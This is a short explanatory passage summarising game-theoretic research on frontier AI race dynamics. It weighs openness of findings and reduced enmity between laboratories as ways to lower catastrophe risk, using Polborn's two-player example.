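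For AI, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that full openness could eliminate the race. If every laboratory published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals. A partial release could therefore turn a laggard with no hope of winning into one capable enough to gamble, which Stafford and colleagues consider more dangerous.

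**Less enmity** is the most reliable of the three recommendations because it never increases the risk in the race model or in any of the three general models. Fear of a disaster is a less reliable restraint, since in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* a larger shared catastrophe doesn't deter the race.

Reducing enmity has limits. In Polborn's two-player example, the risk falls from 16% to 9% if both players halve the value they place on winning, but it stays at 16% if only one does. An agreement that reassures most competitors may therefore achieve little if it leaves out the one most eager to win. Better relations also can't prevent accidents unrelated to rivalry, such as the one that probably caused the 1977 influenza outbreak.
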